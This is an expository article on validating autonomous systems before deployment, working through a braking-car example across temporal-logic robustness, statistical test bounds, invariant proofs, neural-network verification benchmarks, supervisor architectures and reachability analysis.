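# Validating the safety of autonomous systems offline, before deployment: proofs, reachability, simulation and recorded data

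## What offline validation sets out to show

Offline validation is the attempt to judge, before an autonomous system goes into use, whether it will behave acceptably. The system might be a self-driving car, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, or a computed policy for dosing hospital patients. Developers work from mathematical models, simulations and recorded data because running the system and counting the accidents would be dangerous and, where accidents are rare, too slow.

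The methods come from logic, control theory, optimisation and the statistics of rare events, fields that developed mostly separately, but they can all start from the same description of the problem. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give that description in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, for systems in which software and physical machinery interact over time. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) still sets up the testing of maritime systems in nearly the same terms.

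### The parts of a validation problem

The *system under test* is the autonomous system, including its sensing, decision-making and control. Developers hold it fixed while they validate it. The *environment model* is a mathematical or simulated description of everything the system interacts with, and a *disturbance* is anything that can vary in this model. The Stanford AI Lab gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples. One run of the system in its environment produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states over time. A *specification* defines precisely which trajectories are acceptable, and a trajectory that violates it is called a *counterexample* or a failure.

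Validating a system usually requires modeling its environment too, because the specification covers both. For example, you can't tell whether a car avoids pedestrians by examining only the car.

Once the system and the environment model are fixed, only the disturbances can vary. The trajectory s of a run is then a function of the whole sequence of disturbances x, written s = f(x). Most of the difficulty comes from the number of possible sequences. A simulation of 100 steps with only ten possible disturbances at each step has 10^100 possible runs. Many methods also need a probability density p(x), which describes how likely each sequence is. Engineers build it from expert judgement or fit it to data, and it can be wrong, like any other part of the environment model.

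All of this happens offline, whereas monitoring happens while the system is working. Maler points out in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* that an offline check can wait until a run has ended and then go through the trace in both directions, and that the trace can come from a real system or a simulator. A monitor on a working system has to react while there is still time to act, so it should raise the alarm when a value gets close to its limit, before it crosses it.

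Methods also differ in how much they use of the system's internals. White-box methods reason about its equations, code or network weights, and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Black-box methods only feed in disturbances and observe the output. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about, so the label depends partly on size. Engineers can prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but they generally have to test one with millions of parameters as a black box, even if every weight is public.

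Verification means proving that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking whether it does its job in the place where people will use it. Pezze and Young's software testing textbook attributes the difference to the specification, since a program can conform to a written specification and still fail to meet the user's real needs. Maler, writing about physical systems, says that formal verification presupposes a very faithful model, requirements that accurately separate good behaviour from bad, and a system small enough to compute with. He adds that the first two rarely hold outside some hardware and software components. That seems right, and it is a reason to read every proof about a car or an aircraft as a proof about a model of one.

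### A specification with a number attached

"The car must not hit the obstacle" is clear enough for people but not for a program that has to sort a million trajectories. The precise version used here is: the gap to the obstacle is always positive. In signal temporal logic, a formal language for properties of measured quantities over time, it reads

□ (g > 0)

where g is the gap in metres and the box means "at every moment from now on". Other operators express "eventually" and "until", and each can carry a time window. A formula of the "always" kind states a safety property, meaning that some bad event never happens, and one concrete trajectory is enough to refute it. A requirement that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, is more awkward: when a simulation stops without the good event, it may only have stopped too soon.

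A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close a signal came to the opposite verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows two signals that both satisfy the rule "after dropping below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but a little added noise makes the other fail. The paper defines *robustness* as the size of the perturbation that a signal can tolerate before the verdict flips, with a minus sign if the signal already violates the rule.

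Computing that distance directly would mean searching over all possible signals. Fainekos and Pappas instead build an estimate from the parts of the formula. Each elementary condition contributes its margin, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, "not" flips the sign, and "always" takes the smallest margin over time. For □ (g > 0), the result is the smallest gap along the trajectory. For longer formulas, the estimate can be smaller than the true distance, which errs on the side of caution. The sign of the estimate is still reliable. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that positive robustness implies that the signal satisfies the specification and negative robustness implies that the signal violates it. The theorem does not cover a robustness of exactly zero.

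The size of a robustness value needs more careful interpretation than its sign. Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. By the recipe above, we take the larger of two values at each instant, the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100, and the rule's robustness is the smallest result over time. Two aircraft 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically score 2,500 at that instant, and the score does not reflect how close they are vertically. Quantities that tend to be large can dominate robustness in this way.

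### A car that has to stop

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. During a reaction time of 0.5 s, it does not brake and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It then brakes at a constant rate b until it stops.

The example is a special case of a rule from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The rule defines a safe distance behind another car, and a stopped obstacle counts as a leading car with speed zero. The distance allows for acceleration during the reaction time because the rule leaves the car's behaviour in that interval arbitrary, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that accelerating at the maximum rate is the worst thing the car might do.

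In that worst case the car travels 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 21²/(2b) metres to stop. Suppose the obstacle is initially 50 m away. With b = 6 m/s² the car stops after 47 m, so the smallest gap, and hence the robustness, is 3 m. With b = 5 m/s² it would need 54.35 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle. If the model lets the gap go negative after contact, the robustness is −4.35 m.

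The model leaves out road slope, the delay before the brakes take effect, and the possibility that the camera fails to detect the obstacle. Even treating the obstacle as stopped is a choice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car that assumed the vehicle ahead could brake infinitely hard would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and that normal traffic could not flow that way. Less cautious assumptions make driving practical, but the proof then fails if a vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed.

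### The questions one can ask

The main tasks of offline validation, listed below, are defined in terms of f, p and a specification ψ. Corso and colleagues define the last three, but their survey does not cover proof, which they call formal verification.

- Proof: show that f(x) satisfies ψ for every disturbance sequence x that the environment model allows.
- Falsification: find some x for which f(x) violates ψ.
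- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all x for which f(x) violates ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure-probability estimation: compute P_fail, the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x comes from p.

These can give very different results for the braking car. If the acceleration stays at its worst value, b depends on the road, with values near 8 m/s² the most common and lower ones increasingly rare. From 50 m, the car hits the obstacle whenever b is about 5.55 m/s² or less. If the environment model excludes values below 5.6, a proof exists. If it includes icy roads, b = 5 and b = 1 are both counterexamples, though b = 1 is not much help to an engineer. The most likely failure is at about 5.55, since lower values are rarer. The failure probability is the total probability that p assigns to values at or below about 5.55, and it may be large or tiny whatever the likelihood of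 that single most likely failure.

Proof and falsification require only the set of possible disturbances, not a probability distribution p over them. A proof therefore holds for every distribution over that set. A counterexample found by falsification shows that the modeled system is unsafe, but a search that finds none may mean either that the system is safe or that the search was poor.

Some recent work aims to show engineers the different ways a system fails, not just a single failure or a single number. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to reproduce the full distribution of sensing errors that lead to a collision when a car crosses an intersection with another vehicle present.

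### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a system has no safety proof but has completed N runs without a failure. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an unsolved problem how confident one can be in a system when testing has found no failures. The question is hard to answer for elaborate searches, but it has a short answer for plain random trials.

Let each run use a disturbance sequence that comes independently from p. A system with failure probability P_fail gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − P_fail, and through N runs with probability (1 − P_fail)^N. If P_fail were ε or more, that probability would be at most (1 − ε)^N. So choose N large enough that

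(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

A system with a failure probability of ε or more would then pass all N trials with probability at most δ. If the system passes, its developers may claim with confidence 1 − δ that its failure probability is below ε. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the developers need 2,995 clean trials.

For small ε the required number of trials is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses this form for fatal accidents per kilometre. The number depends much more on ε than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it from 2,995 to 4,603, but a tenfold smaller ε requires ten times as many trials. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as a trial and takes the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles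 as ε. At 95% confidence this needs 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

The bound ε is a claim about the system, but δ describes the test: at 95% confidence, a system with a failure rate of ε or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a particular system that passes has a 95% chance of being better than ε. Suppose a hundred developers each test a system that fails in exactly 0.1% of runs. About five of the systems will get through 2,995 trials without a failure, and all five developers will wrongly conclude that their system fails less often than that. The method limits the fraction of bad systems that pass, but the fraction of passing systems that are bad also depends on how many bad ones were tested.

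Stopping early can easily miss a failure. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a looser, general lower bound of about 13.5%.) If one run fails, testing can still support the same claim, but the number of runs required rises from 2,995 to roughly 4,740. The system must also stay the same throughout. A developer who repairs the software after a failure at run 2,000 and then continues to run 2,995 has tested two different systems, and neither has had enough runs to support the claim.

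The trials also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how confident a cautious assessor should be when there is some doubt about independence. If no run fails, confidence eventually falls as clean runs accumulate, because near-identical runs would also produce an unbroken record. A few isolated failures can prevent this fall. If the runs were near-identical, one failure would be expected to come with others, so a long clean stretch after a failure is evidence that they are not.

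In practice, the most important condition is that the trials come from the distribution the claim is about. If the braking car makes 2,995 clean stops on dry asphalt, its developers still have no evidence about how it brakes in rain, and more stops on dry asphalt won't provide any. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to test mileage, which a company can accumulate on empty roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock's calculation as straightforward inference but points out that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Trials that a search algorithm has picked for their difficulty also violate the condition, because they overrepresent hard cases. Estimating a failure probability from them requires a correction such as importance sampling, which reweights each run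 by how likely it was under p.

When trials are simulated, the distribution in question is the simulator's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that even a simulator known to predict one driving policy's accident rate may not do so for the next. Their example is a new policy that, once in a hundred million times, does something so strange that human drivers react in a way nobody had modelled. The argument is logically correct, and it matters most at the rate they have in mind, one death per billion hours of driving. At ε = 0.1%, behaviour that rare would hardly change the estimate, but a strange manoeuvre in one run out of 500 would, and the simulated drivers would still not react to it as real ones do.

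## Proofs about a model of the system

A system can fail on its next run after any number of successful trials. A proof covers every run the model allows, including ones nobody thought to simulate. There are usually infinitely many runs, so a proof can't check them one at a time. The usual approach is to find a condition on the state that no run can break.

### Invariants and the braking car

An *invariant* is a condition that stays true once it is true. To prove that a model is safe, an engineer looks for an invariant that meets three requirements:

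- Every starting state satisfies it.
- If a state satisfies it, so does every state that can come next, whatever the disturbance.
- No unsafe state satisfies it.

The first two keep the condition true throughout every run. By the third, a state in which it is true can't be unsafe.

For the braking car, the invariant must compare the gap g with the distance the car still needs to stop, so that it excludes states where a crash is already unavoidable. The specification itself, that g is positive, doesn't exclude these states and so fails the second requirement. For example, a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s has a positive gap, but it crashes within a tenth of a second.

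Let B be the lowest braking rate that the model allows. A car braking from speed v needs at most v²/(2B) metres to stop, so the candidate is g > v²/(2B). As the car brakes, the gap shrinks at v metres per second, and this bound shrinks at least as fast, at v·b/B metres per second, where b ≥ B is the actual braking rate. The spare gap, g − v²/(2B), therefore never gets smaller. If it is positive when braking begins, it stays positive, and so does g.

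The half second before braking needs a longer formula. With r seconds of reaction time left, the car needs

vr + r² + (v + 2r)²/(2B)

metres. The first two terms are the distance it covers if it accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes engage, and v + 2r is the speed it then reaches. This requirement falls by v metres per second if the car accelerates at the full 2 m/s², and faster if it accelerates less. The gap falls by exactly v, so again the spare gap never shrinks. At r = 0 the formula becomes v²/(2B), which joins the two phases. At the start, with v = 20 and r = 0.5, the required gap is

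10 + 0.25 + 21²/(2B) metres.

The required distance is 47.0 m if B is 6 m/s² and 65.4 m if B is 4 m/s². A starting distance of 50 m is therefore enough for the proof when B is 6 m/s², with 3 m to spare, but is 15.4 m too short when B is 4 m/s².

A proof made with B = 6 therefore doesn't cover a wet road on which the brakes manage only 4. The algebra is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has there. The developers could use B = 4 everywhere, but the car would then react 18.4 m earlier on dry roads too. Either way, they have to get the value of B from measurements of real brakes, tyres and roads.

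A failed proof attempt generally shows only that one condition didn't work, and a better one might. Here, though, the formula is exact. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 65.4 m, so the proof fails at 50 m because the car would crash in the model.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* expresses the same argument as a function of the state. The function must be negative at every starting state and zero or more at every unsafe state, and it must never increase along any trajectory. Its value therefore stays negative along any trajectory from a starting state, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. For the braking phase, v²/(2B) − g is such a function.

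Engineers can check a barrier certificate without solving the equations of motion, by checking the function's rate of change at each state, which is often plain algebra. Finding the function is the hard part. For systems with polynomial equations, engineers often write down a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an optimiser to search for values that make it meet the three conditions. Another option is to train a neural network as the certificate and then prove that the trained network meets the conditions.

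### Theorem provers and model checkers

Proofs on paper contain mistakes, and they get long when a controller keeps switching between modes such as cruising and braking. *Differential dynamic logic*, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, is a formal language for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. Its central formula, [α]P, means that P holds after every possible run of the program α, and α may contain differential equations. For the braking phase, with B positive, the claim reads

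v ≥ 0 ∧ g > v²/(2B) → [(b := ∗; ?b ≥ B; {g′ = −v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0})∗] g > 0

Inside the square brackets, b := ∗ picks any braking rate, and the test ?b ≥ B discards rates below B. The part in braces lets the car move according to the two equations for any length of time, as long as v isn't negative. The last star repeats these steps any number of times, so the braking rate may change during the stop.

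KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. The user supplies the invariant g > v²/(2B), and the prover splits the claim into the three requirements listed above. To check the motion, it compares the rates of change of the invariant's two sides, which leaves an inequality that an arithmetic solver can decide. A small core checks every logical step, so a bug elsewhere in the prover can't produce a false theorem, though the arithmetic solver still has to be correct. Because B stays a symbol, one proof covers every minimum braking rate. For a car that starts braking at 21 m/s, g must exceed 36.75 m if B is 6 and 55.1 m if B is 4. Accounting for the 10.25 m travelled during the reaction time would require the longer formula as a further invariant. Researchers have also used this logic on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The main drawback is the expert time required, since somebody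 usually has to think of the invariant.

*Model checking* needs less ingenuity. The model must have finitely many states. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every transition and records the states it has visited. If it finds an unsafe state, it returns the path there as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the model is safe. Recording states saves work because the checker never has to explore the same state twice. The 100-step simulation mentioned earlier has 10^100 possible runs, but if its model has only a million states, with ten disturbances possible in each, the checker has at most ten million transitions to follow. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so twenty variables with ten values each already give 10^20 states. The engineer also has to round speeds and distances to a finite grid or group them into ranges,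 which can change the model's behaviour unless it is done carefully.

Model checking is the formal method that robotics researchers use most. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving. To describe the robot, 117 papers used states and transitions, and only 12 used differential equations. Most of this work therefore seems to prove properties of a robot's decisions while heavily simplifying its motion. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a machine-learning component.

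Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge a bias in these counts. Their search terms included model checking and theorem proving by name, so other methods may be underrepresented. They also couldn't search Springer's database directly, and many formal-methods conferences publish with Springer. They found that 17% of papers combined several formal methods, compared with 13% in an earlier survey, but the two surveys used different search methods, so this small rise may not reflect a real change.

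### Neural networks: bounds and case splitting

A trained neural network is a long formula with thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody can find an invariant by reading it. Verifiers therefore check only whether every input in a given region produces an output that meets a given condition. The region might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph by at most 1/255 in each pixel value, and the condition might be that the label stays the same.

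Most of these networks are built from sums and a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a very small network,

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

The method that needs the least computation is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates the range of each operation in the formula in turn. The first ReLU has a value between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, which is the range [−1, 2]. This range is guaranteed to contain every output, but it is too wide. Its upper bound combines the largest value of the first ReLU, which occurs at x = 1, with the smallest value of the second, which requires x to be zero or less.

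Splitting at x = 0 fixes this. For x below 0, the second ReLU is off and y = x + 1, which runs from 0 to 1. For x above 0, both are on and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1]. The verifier must keep the terms as linear expressions in x so that the two x's cancel. With intervals alone, the upper half would still give [0, 2].

Modern verifiers often avoid the split by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines, a method called linear bound propagation. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Since x + 1 is never negative here, y equals x + 1 − ReLU(x), so y is at least (x + 1)/2, which is never below 0, and at most 1 + (1 − α)x. Over the whole range, this gives an upper bound of 2 with α = 0 and 1, the true maximum, with α = 1. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, adjusts the slopes by gradient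 ascent to tighten the bounds.

In larger networks, the bounds may be too loose to prove the property whatever slopes are chosen. The verifier then splits the input region, or splits on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and computes new bounds for each case. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the rest again. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, so the verifier can finish in a practical time only if it rules out most of them in large groups.

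### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, and without these it settled 91%.

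The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' report.

| Task | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
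| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifying small networks has become much faster. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and some never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The first row of the table concerns learned certificates of the kind described above. The verifier has to check their conditions over the whole range of states, which have two to six dimensions.

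The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is almost two thousand times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, and the transformer problems exclude any that a simpler method could prove. The traffic-sign result is more worrying for self-driving cars. The 45 problems test three sign images on each of three networks, with five sizes of permitted change. No tool proved that the label stays the same in any of them, and α,β-CROWN found a change that alters the label in 36.

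Because a verifier is software, a bug can make it declare an unsafe network safe. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues count 955 penalties for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The penalties cover missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it had found. α,β-CROWN's one penalty came on a benchmark that its team designed to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

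False proofs can also go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a claim of safety as correct unless a tool produces a valid counterexample. Three of the 2026 results show the extent of this problem.

- A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer problems, when α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT came tenth overall and incurred ten penalties elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. I would not count those 200 as proofs without a separate check.
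- SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples, and its developer openly calls its safety verdicts unsound. The organisers still credited it with 204 of them.
- On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN declared 34 properties true and 16 false, while two other tools returned 17 counterexamples each. At least one property therefore received both verdicts, and nobody lost points.

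The conflicting verdicts probably result from numerical rounding. The rules give full points for a counterexample that violates the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but they don't use such a counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so a proof can apply to a slightly idealised version of the network.

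As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues set the long-term goal of requiring each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which finished second without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, and with an independent checker, nobody would have to trust that code.

Even a perfect verifier checks only the property it is given. A proof that small pixel changes don't alter an image's label does not show that the label is correct or that the car will brake in time. Proving that the car will brake in time requires analyzing the closed loop, in which each output changes the next input, and tracking sets of states through time.

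### Proving only the supervisor

If a whole robot is too complicated to verify, its developers can add a small component that overrides the rest and verify only that component. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software is unverified code that runs on ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. A separate program monitors the distance sensor, and its one safety requirement is that the robot stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

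The supervisor has one rule: if its information indicates that an obstacle is too close, it sends a stop signal and records that the robot has stopped. A second component, the interceptor, passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but replaces them with zero after a stop signal. Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker on the supervisor and verified a model of the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover.

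The property proved about the supervisor is weaker than the requirement. The proof shows that whenever the supervisor believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. The requirement's "immediately" was replaced with "eventually" because the model checker can't express explicit timing. The property is also about the supervisor's beliefs, so it doesn't cover a sensor that misses the obstacle or wheels that keep turning.

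The interceptor proof also has a gap, because it covers a Dafny version of the core logic, while the real interceptor is a Python program. According to the paper, normal driving resumes once stop signals cease to arrive, but in the Dafny version the robot stays stopped until an explicit message cancels the stop. This particular difference looks harmless because the Dafny version is more cautious, but the proof could not have revealed it.

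Neither proof shows that 5 cm is enough. According to the formula from the braking car, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop, before counting any reaction time. To stop within 5 cm, it would have to travel below about 0.45 m/s. A full argument would need a speed limit, a braking rate and a maximum delay, all of which require measurement.

Benjumea and colleagues also tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, including with obstacles they moved while it was driving. In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In simulation, the supervisor stepped in so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. They point out that a stopped robot may still be unsafe, since it may have stopped next to a hazard. They also note that the two systems still share a sensor and a computer, and say that a final version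 should give each system its own.

Despite these gaps, the approach seems sound to me. The supervisor is a few lines long, so people can inspect the assumptions behind its proof, which would be hopeless to try for a whole navigation system. The approach works best where there is a simple action that is nearly always safe. A slow robot in a storeroom can stop, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway or an aircraft in flight often has no such action.

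### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to very capable AI systems. The approach has three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can include uncertainty, so the proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. The braking car example has the same division into environment model, specification and proof, but its model covers much less of the world.

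In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the weak point of such proofs is the world model they rely on. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to get models and measurements of the starting conditions accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. He says engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

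Steve Omohundro, one of those advocates, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of Dickson's specific points and accepts that the rare use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thinks past experience is a poor guide, because he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems with far greater mathematical ability. Greater mathematical ability is a good answer to the complaint that proofs take too much expert labour, but not to the complaint about measurements, because someone still has to measure conditions such as how slippery the road is.

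The sceptics are most convincing about biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because we still don't know what much human genetic material does. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also thinks that developers who restricted themselves to such software, and gave up generally capable AI, couldn't compete.

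Max Tegmark argues for optimism in *Provably Safe AI*. He describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. He calls this a toy example, but concludes that it would be reasonable to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans selling drugs without them. The example shows that people can sometimes replace a learned black box with a program they can verify. But it has little bearing on Dickson's objection, because addition has a complete mathematical definition and involves no measurements.

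The two sides are closer on the braking car than their general statements suggest. Suppose engineers have proved that the car stops in time whenever B is at least 6 m/s², and know that the brakes fall short of this on at most 0.1% of stops. If the model's other assumptions hold, the failure probability is at most 0.1%. Because of the proof, engineers can support this bound by measuring B instead of checking every possible trajectory. By the rule for clean trials, 2,995 independent braking measurements with none below 6 m/s² would support the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence, provided they came from the roads and weather in which people will use the car.

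This works because the argument depends on only a few physical quantities, such as the braking rate, the reaction time and the distance to the obstacle. Dickson's objection is much stronger when nobody can list the quantities that matter, as with a system that gives people advice or designs molecules. Ordinary traffic falls between these cases. Engineers can measure brakes on a test track, but a limit on what other drivers might do is much harder to justify.

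## Computing all the states a system can reach

An invariant proves safety without following any run, but somebody has to find it first. Reachability analysis instead computes the states the system can reach. A program starts with every possible initial state, computes every state the system could be in a moment later, and repeats this step until the end of the period being checked.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

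The *forward reachable set* at time T contains every state that the system can be in at that time. For a system without disturbances, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, define it as

R_T(S₀) = { φ(T, x₀) : x₀ ∈ S₀ }

where S₀ is the set of starting states and φ(T, x₀) is the state that the system reaches from x₀ after time T. With disturbances, the set contains the result of every disturbance sequence that the environment model allows. A safety check needs the sets for all times up to T, since a car that hits an obstacle after two seconds may be somewhere harmless in the model after five.

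The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which some disturbance can bring the system into an unsafe state by time T. For a car that is already braking at 6 m/s² or more, and a T long enough for it to stop, these are the states where the gap g is at most v²/12. The system is safe up to T if the forward sets contain no unsafe state or, equivalently, if no starting state lies in the backward set. The forward computation covers only one chosen set of starting states, while the backward computation covers every possible starting state.

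For most systems nobody can compute either set exactly, so tools compute an over-approximation. If an over-approximation of the forward sets contains no unsafe states, neither do the true sets, so the system is safe in the model. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them.

Suppose the braking car always starts to brake when it is two seconds from the obstacle, at some speed between 10 and 20 m/s, and brakes at exactly 6 m/s². At 20 m/s it has 40 m and needs 33.3 m, and at lower speeds it has more room to spare. The smallest box around these starting states combines any gap from 20 to 40 m with any speed from 10 to 20 m/s. This includes a car 20 m away at 20 m/s, which crashes, so the proof fails although every real starting state is safe. The proof succeeds with four smaller boxes, each covering 2.5 m/s of the speed range, because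 the tightest case is then a car at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m, which stops with 1.7 m to spare. Tools constantly split boxes this way, but the number of boxes multiplies with every variable they split.

### One step of set propagation

The forward method, *set propagation*, begins with a choice of shape for the sets.

- A box gives a separate range for each variable. It is quick to compute with, but it can't express that faster cars are further away.
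- A polytope is a convex region with flat faces. It can express such relations, but the number of faces or corners may grow very quickly.
- A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of line segments called generators, c + a₁g₁ + … + a_m g_m, where each a ranges from −1 to 1.
- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the deviations of the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the error. It can represent curved sets.

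A box can represent the possible states of the braking car. At the start, the gap is between 39 and 40 m and the speed is between 20 and 21 m/s. The braking rate may be anything from 6 to 8 m/s², and a step lasts 0.1 s. The program first moves the box as if the car were not braking, which shortens the gap by 2 to 2.1 m. It then adds braking as the disturbance, which lowers the speed by 0.6 to 0.8 m/s and leaves the gap 3 to 4 cm longer than it would be without braking. The new box covers gaps from 36.93 to 38.04 m and speeds from 19.2 to 20.4 m/s.

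This box is slightly too large. It includes a car 36.93 m away moving at 19.2 m/s, but only the car that starts fastest and brakes least gets that close, and it is still moving at 20.4 m/s. The program must also cover the moments between the two steps. Because the gap and speed both fall throughout, a box from 36.93 to 40 m and from 19.2 to 21 m/s covers them, and the program checks this larger box against the obstacle.

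When the dynamics are nonlinear, a common method replaces the equations with a linear approximation around a point near the middle of the set, bounds the approximation's error over the whole set, and adds that error as one more disturbance. To leading order, the error grows with the square of the set's width, so a wide set produces a large error, which makes the next set wider.

JuliaReach, an open-source tool that uses Taylor models, bounds its errors differently. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool first computes a polynomial without a guarantee and proposes an error interval. JuliaReach then substitutes both into the integral form of the equations. If the result fits inside the original polynomial plus its interval, the true solutions must lie there too. Otherwise the tool widens the interval or shortens the time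 step and tries again.

A finished computation normally covers only the chosen period. But if the dynamics don't depend on time and the set at some step lies inside the set from an earlier step, the sets in between contain all later states, so the proof holds forever.

### The wrapping effect

Enclosing the reachable set in an upright box at every step can make the estimate too large to be useful, even without disturbances. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45° at each step, as they can for a frictionless oscillator with suitably scaled position and velocity. The starting set is a square from −1 to 1 in both variables. After one step it is a diamond whose corners are √2 from the centre, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square.

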